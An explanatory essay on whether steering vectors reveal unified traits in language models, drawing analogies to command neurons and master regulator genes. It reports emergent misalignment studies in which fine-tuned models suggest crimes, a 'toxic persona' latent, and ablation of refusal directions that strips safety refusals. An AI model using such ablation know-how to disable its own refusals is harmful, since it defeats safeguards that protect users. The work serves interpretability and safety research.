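# Whether a direction that controls a trait shows that the trait is a single feature inside a language model

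## What a trait-controlling direction is and four readings of it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adjusting the numbers inside it while it runs. A researcher finds a vector (a list of numbers) associated with a trait, such as flattery or malice, and adds it to the model's internal activity, which makes the answers more flattering or malicious. Subtracting the vector often has the opposite effect. Researchers have reported such vectors for refusal, honesty, sycophancy, hallucination, humour and the Big Five personality traits. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to older work on word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen".

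This result may sometimes mean that the model contains a single internal quantity for malice and that the researcher has found it, but several quite different internal arrangements would produce the same result. The difference matters to a developer, who can monitor or remove malice if it is one quantity. If it is a dozen separate habits that happen to rise together, removing what they share may leave some of the habits in place.

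### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that work on this vector: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms what is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the update at each layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

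h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to it without overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. In GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, the vector has 768 numbers per token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how each attention head and MLP neuron reads and writes the vector through its own fixed linear maps. A component therefore responds strongly to some directions in the 768-dimensional space and barely to others.

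Here, a direction is a vector v of length one in the residual stream at some layer. The projection of a state h on v, written v·h, is how much of h lies along v. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

### Finding a direction

The usual recipe is a subtraction of averages:

d = (average h on text that shows the trait) − (average h on text that does not)

v = d / ‖d‖

Dividing d by its length, ‖d‖, gives a vector of length one. In a typical case, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 50 prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless answer, averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and scaled it to unit length. The paper warns that such a vector may carry differences in content or style along with the trait. More generally, any two sets of text have a mean difference,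 whether or not the model contains anything that corresponds to their labels.

Researchers get a persona vector when they build the two piles from a description of the trait, a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Lambert describes it, a language model takes the trait's name and a short definition and writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one calling for the trait and one suppressing it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researcher averages and subtracts as before. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of short written answers and their scoring, used 20 questions per trait. It kept an answer only if a judge model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, and it took the vector from a layer about halfway through the model.

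The recipe works only if the model will act out the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits on two open-weight models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there was nothing to average. But when the researchers took a vector from a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss-20b (one given some further training) and added it to the original, it did produce the trait. So a failed extraction is weak evidence that the model lacks the direction.

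### Adding, removing and measuring

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the stream as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector is added, and a negative α pushes the other way. In Lambert's example of a vector for "evil", the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical at α = 0.5, it suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. These values can't be compared directly between papers. Persona-vector studies usually multiply the raw difference d, whose length varies, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) scales its directions to length one and uses α = 100 in one model and 2.5 in another. If adding v produces the trait, v is sufficient for it.

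Ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

After this step the projection on v is exactly zero and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. Joad and colleagues added their directions at one layer but ablated them at every layer, which makes sense because a later component could otherwise write the removed part back. If the trait disappears under ablation, v is necessary for it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that nothing guarantees the altered state is one the model can process properly, and reports that ablation produced nonsense in one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Zero is just one possible value of v·h, and the model's ordinary states may never come near it.

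A researcher can also use projection as a measurement, by running the model without intervention and recording v·h. Lambert reports that the projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its answer. This is useful for monitoring, but a quantity can track a trait without helping to produce it.

Sparse autoencoders supply directions by another route. Models seem to store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction, an arrangement called superposition, and as a result a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a model's activity to undo this. It turns a state h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state from them:

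h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

Each entry zⱼ is an SAE latent, each dⱼ is that latent's direction in the residual stream, and b is a constant offset. A researcher doesn't have to name a trait in advance, but looks afterwards at the texts on which a latent is most active and guesses what it stands for. To steer with a latent, one adds a multiple of dⱼ, as with v.

### Traits, personas and emergent misalignment

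A trait is a tendency that appears across many situations. Sycophancy, for example, includes praising a weak essay, giving in when a user insists on a wrong answer, and agreeing with whatever politics the user seems to hold. A persona is a character with many traits that the model can speak as, such as the helpful Assistant in a chat product.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.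 The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer to look for latents that had become more active after the bad training, and one stood out. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour.

### Four ways to read a successful result

The most common reading is a unified trait, in which all of the trait's behaviours depend on one internal variable in proportion to its value. If the trait is flattery, increasing the variable would increase every kind of flattery, and removing it would eliminate them all.

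The direction could also be a gate, an internal variable that selects or releases behaviour stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues lean towards this reading of their strongest latent. The pretraining texts that activate it most are mainly quotations from morally dubious characters, and it is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. They take it to represent a simulated character and call it the "toxic persona" latent. On their account, the model learned many characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to answer as one of the nastier ones. The persona selection model, a more general theory, treats most of what developers train into a model as the choice of such a character. On this reading, the bank robbery answer comes from the character, and the direction only selects that character.

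A scattered trait is a set of separate mechanisms for separate behaviours that share a name and perhaps a cause. On this reading, the direction works because it overlaps a little with each mechanism and pushes them all at once. Wang and colleagues also have some evidence for this. Ten latents were effective at steering misalignment, and their effects differed. The toxic-persona latent made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. The ten could be several personas or several parts of one scattered disposition, and the steering results alone do not show which.

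The last possibility is an artificial push, in which the added vector produces the trait through a process that the model does not use on its own.

These readings can overlap. A gate may release behaviours that are scattered downstream of it, and increasing a real trait variable by a large enough amount may also produce artificial effects.

### A worked example with four behaviours

Suppose the residual stream has four numbers and the trait consists of four behaviours. The direction is v = (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length one, and the current state is h = (3, 1, 0, 0), so v·h = 2. In the scattered network, the strength of each behaviour equals the corresponding coordinate of h. In the unified network, every behaviour has a strength of half of v·h. A third network, which is gated, stores four strengths, such as (4, 1, 2, 3), and applies them in full to the behaviours once v·h passes 1.

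| Network | Behaviours at the start | After adding 4v | After removing the component along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Scattered | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 0, −1, −1 |
| Gate | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding 4v adds 2 to every coordinate. In the scattered network, this directly raises each behaviour by 2. In the unified network, v·h rises from 2 to 6, so half of it rises from 1 to 3, and every behaviour again rises by 2. Steering along v changes behaviour equally in both networks at any dose, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

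Ablation can distinguish the unified network from the scattered one, but only if the experimenter scores the four behaviours separately. It subtracts 1 from each coordinate, which takes all four unified behaviours to zero but leaves the scattered network with behaviour 1 at strength 2 and two behaviours below zero, at values the network might never reach by itself. The average strength of the behaviours falls from 1 to 0 in both networks, so an experimenter whose judge model gives one overall score for the trait would see the same fall in both.

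Even that is not enough if the test prompts are badly chosen. Suppose the state had been (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing the component along v then gives (0, 0, 0, 0), so the scattered trait vanishes as completely as the unified one. We should expect roughly this situation when training has raised all the behaviours together. This makes a result by Soligo and colleagues hard to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that removing one mean-difference direction at every layer reduced a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Soligo and colleagues wrote that the success of a single direction does not rule out a more complex, multi-dimensional representation.

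The method for finding v does not favour one network over the other either. Suppose four texts each show one behaviour at strength 4 and no others, so the scattered network's states are (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0) and so on. Their average is (1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting a neutral average of zero and scaling to length one gives v, although no single text had a state that resembled v. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through training, treats a persona vector as a summary of the model's representations and does not claim that it fully explains the mechanism. Venkatesh and Kurapath address a formal version of this worry in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), where they prove a result on when steering vectors cannot be uniquely identified.

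The gate responds differently to dose. At the start, v·h is 2, which is already past the threshold, so all four stored behaviours appear and a higher dose changes nothing. Ablation closes the gate and removes all four, as in the unified network. From the ablated state, a dose of 0.5 has no effect, while doses of 2 and 4 both fully restore all four behaviours.

Real dose curves seldom show a sudden jump. Lambert cites work by Feng and colleagues on ten Big Five vectors, one for each end of each dimension, in which measured personality scores rose almost linearly with the dose α for nine of the ten. This is some evidence against a simple switch, but averaging over prompts can make a switch look gradual. Suppose a gate opens when the projection passes 1. Prompts that start at 0, −1, −2 and −3 then need doses just above 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the average rises in even steps although each prompt flips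 all at once. Measuring the trait in single answers to one prompt as the dose rises would be more informative. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the trait may already be near the top of the judge's scale. Zeng and colleagues label a trait "natural" when the model scores at least 70 out of 100 before steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. All nine of their traits for autonomous task work, such as resourcefulness, met this definition in both models.

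Joad and colleagues found something close to the scattered pattern in refusal. They computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer and requests that assume the model has a body. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Ablating them had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the model refused almost none of the safety-related prompts but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the vague, unsupported or humanising ones. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly, and the researchers also found a core of SAE latents that the different kinds of refusal share. Refusal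 seems to be partly shared and partly separate across these kinds of prompt, a possibility that the four-number example leaves out.

### When the push is artificial

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the standard illustration of an artificial push. Its toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it were changed.

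The direction u = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the first two hidden values. Copying the state along u from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The information about x came from the disconnected first value, and the output changed through the dormant second value. This makes u look like the direction where the network stores x, although the network normally computes its output from the third value alone, which did not change. Ablation is misleading too. Removing the component along u from (1, 0, 1) gives (½, −½, 1) and reduces the output to 0, so u would appear both sufficient and necessary. Makelov and colleagues point out that the labels are somewhat arbitrary in such a small network, because a rotation of the hidden values makes u the faithful direction. The distinction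 is more meaningful in a real transformer, which has separate components.

They found a real case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to an unnamed person, the model fills in "Mary". An optimiser searched one MLP layer for the direction with the largest effect on the answer. Copying activity between sentences along the direction it found cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer had no such effect. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights discard, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same search in the residual stream gave a direction whose effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% under this test, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. This is somewhat reassuring for trait vectors, nearly all of which are in the residual stream.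 Wu and colleagues have disputed the interpretation of the MLP case.

In the residual-stream result, copying the entire state produced 123.6%, less than copying one direction inside it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state, so one part can exceed the total only if the rest has an opposing effect. A search that optimizes for larger effects tends to pick such parts, and most of the excess in their experiments disappeared when they changed the search objective. A stronger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction is the model's own. Mean-difference vectors avoid this bias because they are computed without using the output, but the choice of dose is still subject to it. Joad and colleagues looked for the smallest α that gave at least 90% refusal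 on harmful prompts, and Wang and colleagues used the strongest dose that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Neither rule ties the dose to the range of v·h that the model reaches without intervention.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) introduces the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states and becomes influential under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, where they were inactive on every test prompt, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones did little to detect reliance on these pathways. On a pronoun task, two of the usual distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes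 that depended on a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons working outside their normal range. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a subject–verb agreement task did, but only with an optimised search that Liu and Chen had barred from using the direction that carries the information. The tasks tested grammar and pronouns, not traits, and checking for neurons outside their normal range misses any pathway whose individual neurons all stay within theirs.

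## Switches in biology: command neurons and master regulator genes

Biologists had to interpret this kind of result long before anyone steered a language model. Stimulating one nerve cell can make an animal perform a complete escape, and switching on one gene can make a fly grow an eye on its leg. Later experiments showed that the explanation is more complicated than the escape being stored in the cell or the eye in the gene. The tests that biologists developed along the way also apply, with some changes, to directions in a language model.

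### Command neurons

A crayfish escapes sudden threats by flexing its tail, which propels it through the water. Four unusually thick nerve fibres, a medial pair and a lateral pair, run along its nerve cord. The 2022 review *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* describes how the physiologist C.A.G. Wiersma isolated these fibres in 1938 and stimulated them one at a time. A single stimulus to any of the four made the tail muscles contract, and the response was all or nothing. In 1947 he reported that stimulating either medial fibre produced the full, stereotyped tail-flip. Biologists began to call such cells command neurons and later applied the name to cells in many other animals.

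Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, complained that the term had become ambiguous. Most authors used it for any neuron that evoked a response when stimulated, whatever the neuron normally did. Kupfermann and Weiss (1990), in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, recalled that their own research had made them wary. They had studied a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* whose very wide connections made it look like an ideal command neuron. Stimulating it never evoked a behaviour and only altered activity that other neurons had already started, yet some researchers were calling this family of cells command neurons.

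They proposed that a command neuron must be "both necessary and sufficient for the initiation of a given behavior", and gave three tests:

1. Record the neuron while the animal receives a stimulus and performs the behaviour, to learn its normal firing pattern.
2. Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the behaviour.
3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour occurs.

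The third test is stricter than most steering experiments. The equivalent in a language model would be to add a direction only at strengths the model reaches by itself, then check for every behaviour that belongs to the trait.

Kupfermann and Weiss also defined a command system, a group of neurons that pass the tests together but not individually. A member that elicits part of the behaviour alone is a command element, and one that elicits nothing alone but changes what the others produce is a modulatory element. More recent work on *Aplysia* suggests that such groups are common. Evans, Barry and colleagues (2021) note in *The Complement of Projection Neurons Activated Determines the Type of Feeding* that several neurons often fire together to start a behaviour. One of the neurons they study can trigger the movements for taking in food, but only after repeated stimulation, so a single brief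 test would have missed its effect.

Whether the crayfish fibres pass the removal test depends on how one defines the behaviour. In 1972 Wine and Krasne implanted electrodes in freely moving crayfish. Sharp taps to the abdomen fired the lateral fibres and threw the animal upwards and forwards, while taps to the front fired the medial fibres and threw it backwards. Both responses began within about 4 milliseconds. But the crayfish also made tail-flips in which no giant fibre fired, especially when a threat developed gradually. These took around 200 milliseconds to start and varied in direction and angle. In a later experiment, young crayfish used all three circuits when dragonfly nymphs attacked them. The crayfish escaped 44 to 50% of the attacks that triggered a giant fibre and 20% of those that triggered the slower circuit. At most, then, the giant fibres are necessary for the fast, stereotyped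 flip, not for tail-flips or escape in general. A trait such as sycophancy is defined much more loosely than a tail-flip, and the result of removing a direction can depend just as much on which behaviours the experimenter counts.

Fish have a similar pair of cells, the Mauthner neurons. A single impulse in either one can bend the fish's body into a C shape, but the cells fail the removal test for command neurons. *Command and the Neural Causation of Behavior* reports that goldfish still produced the full range of escapes after the researcher destroyed both cells. *The archerfish predictive C-start* lists a series of similar experiments in which at least some escapes remained as fast and powerful as before.

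This is a problem for the definition as well as for the Mauthner cell. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, a study of young zebrafish, argues that neurons in larger nervous systems overlap so much in function that any single one is unlikely to be necessary. The researchers described a population of neurons in one visual area as a command system because activating single cells could make a fish start hunting with no prey present, and destroying cells of this type impaired natural hunting. Others have dropped the removal test. *MDN brain descending neurons coordinately activate backward and inhibit forward locomotion* (Carreira-Rosario, Zarin and colleagues, 2018) defines a "command-like" neuron as one whose activation elicits a specific behaviour. This is close to the loose usage that Kupfermann and Weiss objected to, though the suffix makes the weaker claim explicit. A direction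 that has passed only a steering test is command-like in this sense.

### What a command-like neuron sets off

A fruit fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings. Stimulating certain small sets of them is enough to produce forward walking, backward walking or grooming of the antennae, yet many more are active when a fly walks naturally. In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) used laser light to activate the set for each of these behaviours while recording other descending neurons.

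All three sets recruited other descending neurons. A wiring map of the fly brain shows direct connections that may explain this, from the forward walking set to 32 other descending neurons, from the grooming set to 23 and from the backward walking set to 14. To test whether the recruited neurons mattered, the team removed the flies' heads, which flies can survive for hours, and stimulated the cut fibres leading to the body. The flies still walked backward, but stimulation for forward walking produced only a contraction of the abdomen, and stimulation for grooming produced only a movement of the front legs towards the neck.

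Decapitation removes far more than the descending network, so this result alone could have several explanations. The team got better evidence by testing a prediction on nine more sets of neurons. Sets with many connections to other descending neurons should lose their behaviour in headless flies, and sets with few or none should keep it. The results matched the prediction. One set, connected to 20 other descending neurons, makes an intact fly turn but only bends the front legs of a headless one. Another set, connected to none, makes the abdomen dip in both intact and headless flies.

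In an intact fly, then, the test can succeed with two kinds of neuron. Some drive circuits in the nerve cord almost directly, while others start a behaviour that many other neurons must work together to produce. Even the first kind relies on those circuits to produce the steps. The corresponding experiment in a language model would add a direction while disabling the components that normally respond to it.

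Braun and colleagues also checked whether their stimulation resembled natural activity. Stimulating the backward-walking neurons recruited largely the same pattern of neurons as spontaneous backward walking. But stimulating the forward-walking neurons consistently activated a small group that was silent during spontaneous forward walking. The fly walked forward in both cases, so its behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference. Steering a language model can likewise cause unnatural internal activity that is hard to detect from its output.

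### Master regulator genes

Every cell in a fly carries nearly the same genes, and what a cell becomes depends on which of those genes are on. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and turn other genes on or off. Biologists call a transcription factor's gene a master regulator when turning it on seems enough to start the development of a whole tissue or organ.

The most famous example is *eyeless*, a fly gene whose counterpart in mice and humans is *Pax6*. In 1995 Halder, Callaerts and Gehring turned on *eyeless* in the larval tissues that later become wings, legs and antennae, and the adult flies had extra eyes on those body parts. The mouse gene also produced extra eyes, and they were fly eyes. *Pax6 in Collembola* repeated the test with genes from two species of springtail, which are small relatives of insects. Both genes produced fly-type eyes on legs and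 wings, though one produced distinctly smaller eyes. The fly's own cells evidently supplied the instructions for building a compound eye, and the foreign protein only triggered the process.

Most cells do not form eye tissue when *eyeless* is turned on. *Identification of Retinal Transformation Hot Spots in Developing Drosophila Epithelia* describes a screen of 5,037 genetic combinations that turned on *eyeless* or related genes, alone or together, in many different tissues. Only 89 combinations produced adults with extra eyes, all from a limited set of cell populations. Some combinations killed the animal before adulthood, so this figure understates how often the genes could have worked. But timing and lethality do not fully explain the failures. In *The morphogen Decapentaplegic employs a two-tier mechanism*, researchers turned on *eyeless* in one region of the developing wing, and eye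 cells appeared only near a boundary where a particular growth signal is high. *Analysis of the Transcriptomes Downstream of Eyeless* reports that turning on *eyeless* together with a gene from one of three signalling pathways, including the one for that growth signal, produced large areas of extra eye. *Eyeless* is therefore sufficient only in cells that are already in a suitable state. A trait vector may likewise work only under some personas, so it needs testing under more than one.

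Genes other than *eyeless* can start an eye. *Eyeless* belongs to a network that includes *eyes absent* and *sine oculis*, and turning on *eyes absent* can also produce extra eyes, again only in certain hot spots. *Programming Pluripotent Precursor Cells Derived from Xenopus Embryos* reports that seven transcription factors together made early embryonic frog cells form an eye that could replace the animal's own. Removing *eyeless* leaves some mutant flies with small eyes, while others lose their eyes and other parts of the head.

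*MAPK Target Sites of Eyes Absent Are Not Required for Eye Development* describes an experiment on the fly gene *sine oculis* that is especially relevant to steering. Researchers engineered a version of the gene's protein that only turns genes off. It could still produce extra eyes on the antennae, but it could not restore the normal eye in flies whose own copy of the gene was defective. A version that strongly turns genes on failed to produce extra eyes. The paper suggests that converting other tissue into an eye may require different factors from those that build an eye in the usual place. If so, an extra eye is weak evidence about how flies normally grow eyes. The attempted rescue was more informative because it tested whether the engineered protein could replace the natural one. Few steering experiments include a similar test.

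### MyoD and its backup

In the late 1980s researchers found that a single gene, *MyoD*, could turn fibroblasts, which are common connective-tissue cells, into muscle cells. Each of its three close relatives, *Myf5*, *Myf6* and *myogenin*, can also do this alone. Yet *Wnt3a signal pathways activate MyoD expression by targeting cis-elements* recounts that mice without *MyoD* live normally and have no obvious muscle defects. Mice without *Myf5* also have apparently normal muscle, though they die at birth because parts of their ribs are missing and they cannot breathe.

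*Biological Role and Clinical Implications of MYOD1L122R Mutation in Rhabdomyosarcoma*, a review, describes mice lacking both *MyoD* and *Myf5* that were immobile at birth and had no skeletal muscle. It also partly explains why the single knockouts looked so normal, because *Myf5* activity rises substantially in mice without *MyoD*. An experimenter who had tested only *MyoD* would have found that turning it on produces muscle but that the animal doesn't need it, and might have dismissed the first result as an artefact.

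*Myf5* and *MyoD* could cover for each other in two ways. Muscle might come from two separate populations of cells, each using one of the genes, and either population could fill in for the other. Or the same cells might be able to use either protein. *Evolution of Somite Compartmentalization* reports an experiment that killed every cell in which *Myf5* had been active. *MyoD* could not make up for the loss, which favours the second explanation. The review adds that the arrangement differs between species, and that zebrafish without *MyoD* die because some of their muscles depend on it.

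The four genes also have different roles in a living embryo, although each can turn fibroblasts into muscle in a dish. According to *Sequential association of myogenic regulatory factors and E proteins at muscle-specific genes*, mice without *myogenin* still have muscle precursor cells but form very few muscle fibres, so the gene normally acts at a later stage than *MyoD* and *Myf5*. The myogenin and MyoD proteins bind to largely the same genes, which may be why either can convert a fibroblast. Similarly, several directions that each produce the same trait when added to a model could have different roles in the unmodified model.

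### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Biologists often summarise such experiments by saying that a gene or neuron is "necessary and sufficient" for some result. In logic, A is necessary and sufficient for B if B occurs whenever A does and never without it. Almost nothing in biology meets that standard. The 2018 *Nature* editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* points out that papers often apply the phrase to *eyeless*, although an eye also needs other genes to form.

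The editorial responded to Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), who argued in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* that this usage causes errors. For example, they said, researchers discredit command neurons, such as the Mauthner cell, that play a key role but fail an excessively strict test. They also objected to the word "sufficient" in experiments that activate neurons with light, because readers can take it in several ways. They recommended "indispensable and inducing" instead, but preferred that researchers state what each experiment can and cannot support.

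Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two separate experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds it. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work on its own, outside a living system. Interpretability researchers mostly use the words in this sense too, so the logical dispute matters less for them than two other points that Anderson and Sternberg made.

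If activating a population of neurons triggers a behaviour and silencing the same population stops it, different cells within the population may be responsible for the two results. Anderson and Sternberg would therefore call the neurons necessary and sufficient only "as a population". The same ambiguity applies to a direction, because it usually affects many components. Adding the direction might work through one part of the vector, and ablating it through another.

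The other is the distinction between permissive and instructive causes. Petrol is permissive, because a car won't run without it but a fuller tank doesn't make it go faster. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder does. Removing either one stops the car, so only adding more can tell them apart. Ablating a direction that a model needs for any fluent answer would also eliminate flattery, but would tell us little about flattery in particular. A removal test therefore needs a check that other abilities survive.

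In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, an essay in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay argues that researchers who activate one brain area seldom know the state of the circuits between it and the behaviour, and that a change in that state could change the result. She concludes that sufficiency is always conditional, and that the useful work is finding the conditions. The hot spots in flies are a clear example of conditional sufficiency.

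### How far the comparison extends

The biological cases make some inferences about language models look weaker. If adding a vector for malice makes a model propose a bank robbery, the vector may only trigger the proposal while the rest of the model supplies its content, much as a springtail gene can trigger a fly to grow an eye that the fly's own genes build. If ablating the vector leaves the malice in place, the model may still normally use the vector to produce malice, with another mechanism compensating for its loss, as *Myf5* does for *MyoD* in mice. Geneticists addressed this by removing both genes, and researchers have since looked for additional directions that produce the same behaviour in models.

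A neuron or a gene is a physical part that exists before anyone experiments on it, whereas researchers choose a direction from a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, either by averaging activity or by searching for a large effect. Kupfermann and Weiss's three tests therefore provide weaker evidence about directions. A neuron can fail the recording test by staying silent during the behaviour, but a mean-difference vector cannot fail on the texts that produced it, because the average projections of the two sets always differ by ‖d‖, the length of the raw difference. The vector can be tested only on new texts, preferably on different subjects.

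Directions also overlap in a way that genes do not. Deleting *MyoD* leaves the *Myf5* gene intact. Suppose instead that a model has two directions v and w for the same trait, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found. Ablating v changes the state's projection on w as well:

w·h′ = w·h − 0.5(v·h)

If both projections start at 4, ablating v reduces the projection on w to 2. The trait may then vanish because the experiment has disabled one switch and weakened another, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that there was only one. Switches are also harder to count in a model than in a cell. *MyoD* and its relatives are four genes, but v and w lie in a plane that contains infinitely many other directions, and many of those between them may produce the trait too.

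Experiments on models are cleaner in one way. A knockout mouse lacks the gene from the embryo onward, which gives other genes time to compensate, and Anderson and Sternberg note that animals can also adapt in the days or weeks after brain surgery. Rapid, reversible silencing sometimes reveals an effect that permanent damage hides. Ablating a direction while a model runs is more like rapid silencing, because the model's weights stay fixed and it cannot relearn the trait. Any backup mechanism must already have been in the model, although later layers may respond differently to the altered state than to a normal one.

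## Theory: why changed output does not identify a unique direction

A steering experiment shows how a model's output changes when a researcher adds a vector, but not whether a different vector would have had the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that infinitely many others would in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (another version is titled *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*).

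### The null-space argument

Let h be the state at the steered layer and o(h) the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a small enough change to h, calculus gives

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of h. Each cell holds the rate at which that token's logit changes with that entry.

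Suppose Jn = 0 for some vector n, so adding a little of n doesn't change any logit. Then J(v + cn) = Jv + cJn = Jv for every number c, so adding v + cn gives the same output as adding v. The vectors n with Jn = 0 form the null space of J. If the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors give the same output as v.

Suppose the state has three numbers and the model chooses between a polite word, whose logit is h₁ + h₃, and a rude word, whose logit is h₂ + h₃. The rows of J are then (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and n = (1, 1, −1) is in the null space because adding it to the state changes each logit by 1 − 1 = 0. Adding v = (2, 0, 0) raises the polite logit by 2 and leaves the rude logit unchanged, and adding v + n = (3, 1, −1) has the same effect.

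| Vector added | Change in polite logit | Change in rude logit | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| v + n = (3, 1, −1) | +2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| v − 2n = (0, −2, 2) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| v − 5n = (−3, −5, 5) | +2 | 0 | −0.39 |

The vector (0, −2, 2) is perpendicular to v and (−3, −5, 5) points partly away from it, yet all four vectors have the same effect. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that their effects differ.

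Venkatesh and Kurapath also give an argument that does not depend on small changes. One could multiply every state at the layer by an invertible matrix A and alter the next layer's weights to undo it. The model would behave as before, but the vector that steers it would be Av instead of v. They concede that doing this to a finished model requires editing its weights. The argument is also a weaker reason for doubt, because Av has the same role in the rewritten model as v has in the original and differs only in its coordinates.

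### How much of the vector stays fixed

If we remove from each vector in the table the part that lies along n, all four become (4/3, −2/3, 2/3). The same holds in general: if Jv = Jv′, then J(v − v′) = 0, so v and v′ differ only by a vector in the null space and are identical once their null-space parts are removed. A steering vector may therefore contain an arbitrary part that has no effect on the logits, but the rest of it is unique, provided that the researcher matches every logit on a single prompt.

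Trait experiments require much less than that. Suppose a judge scores politeness as the polite logit minus the rude one. Adding (2, 0, 0) increases the polite logit and so raises the score by 2. Adding (0, −2, 0) raises the score by the same amount, but by lowering the rude logit. These two vectors differ by more than a null-space component, so trait scores alone leave more ambiguity about the direction than the null space creates.

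Testing on several prompts reduces the ambiguity, because J changes with the prompt. On another prompt the rude logit might be h₂ alone. Adding (0, −2, 2) would then lower it by 2, while adding v would leave it unchanged, so the two vectors would no longer have the same effect. A vector leaves the output unchanged on every prompt only if it is in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that more prompts don't help when all of them share a null space, but they did not measure whether real prompts do.

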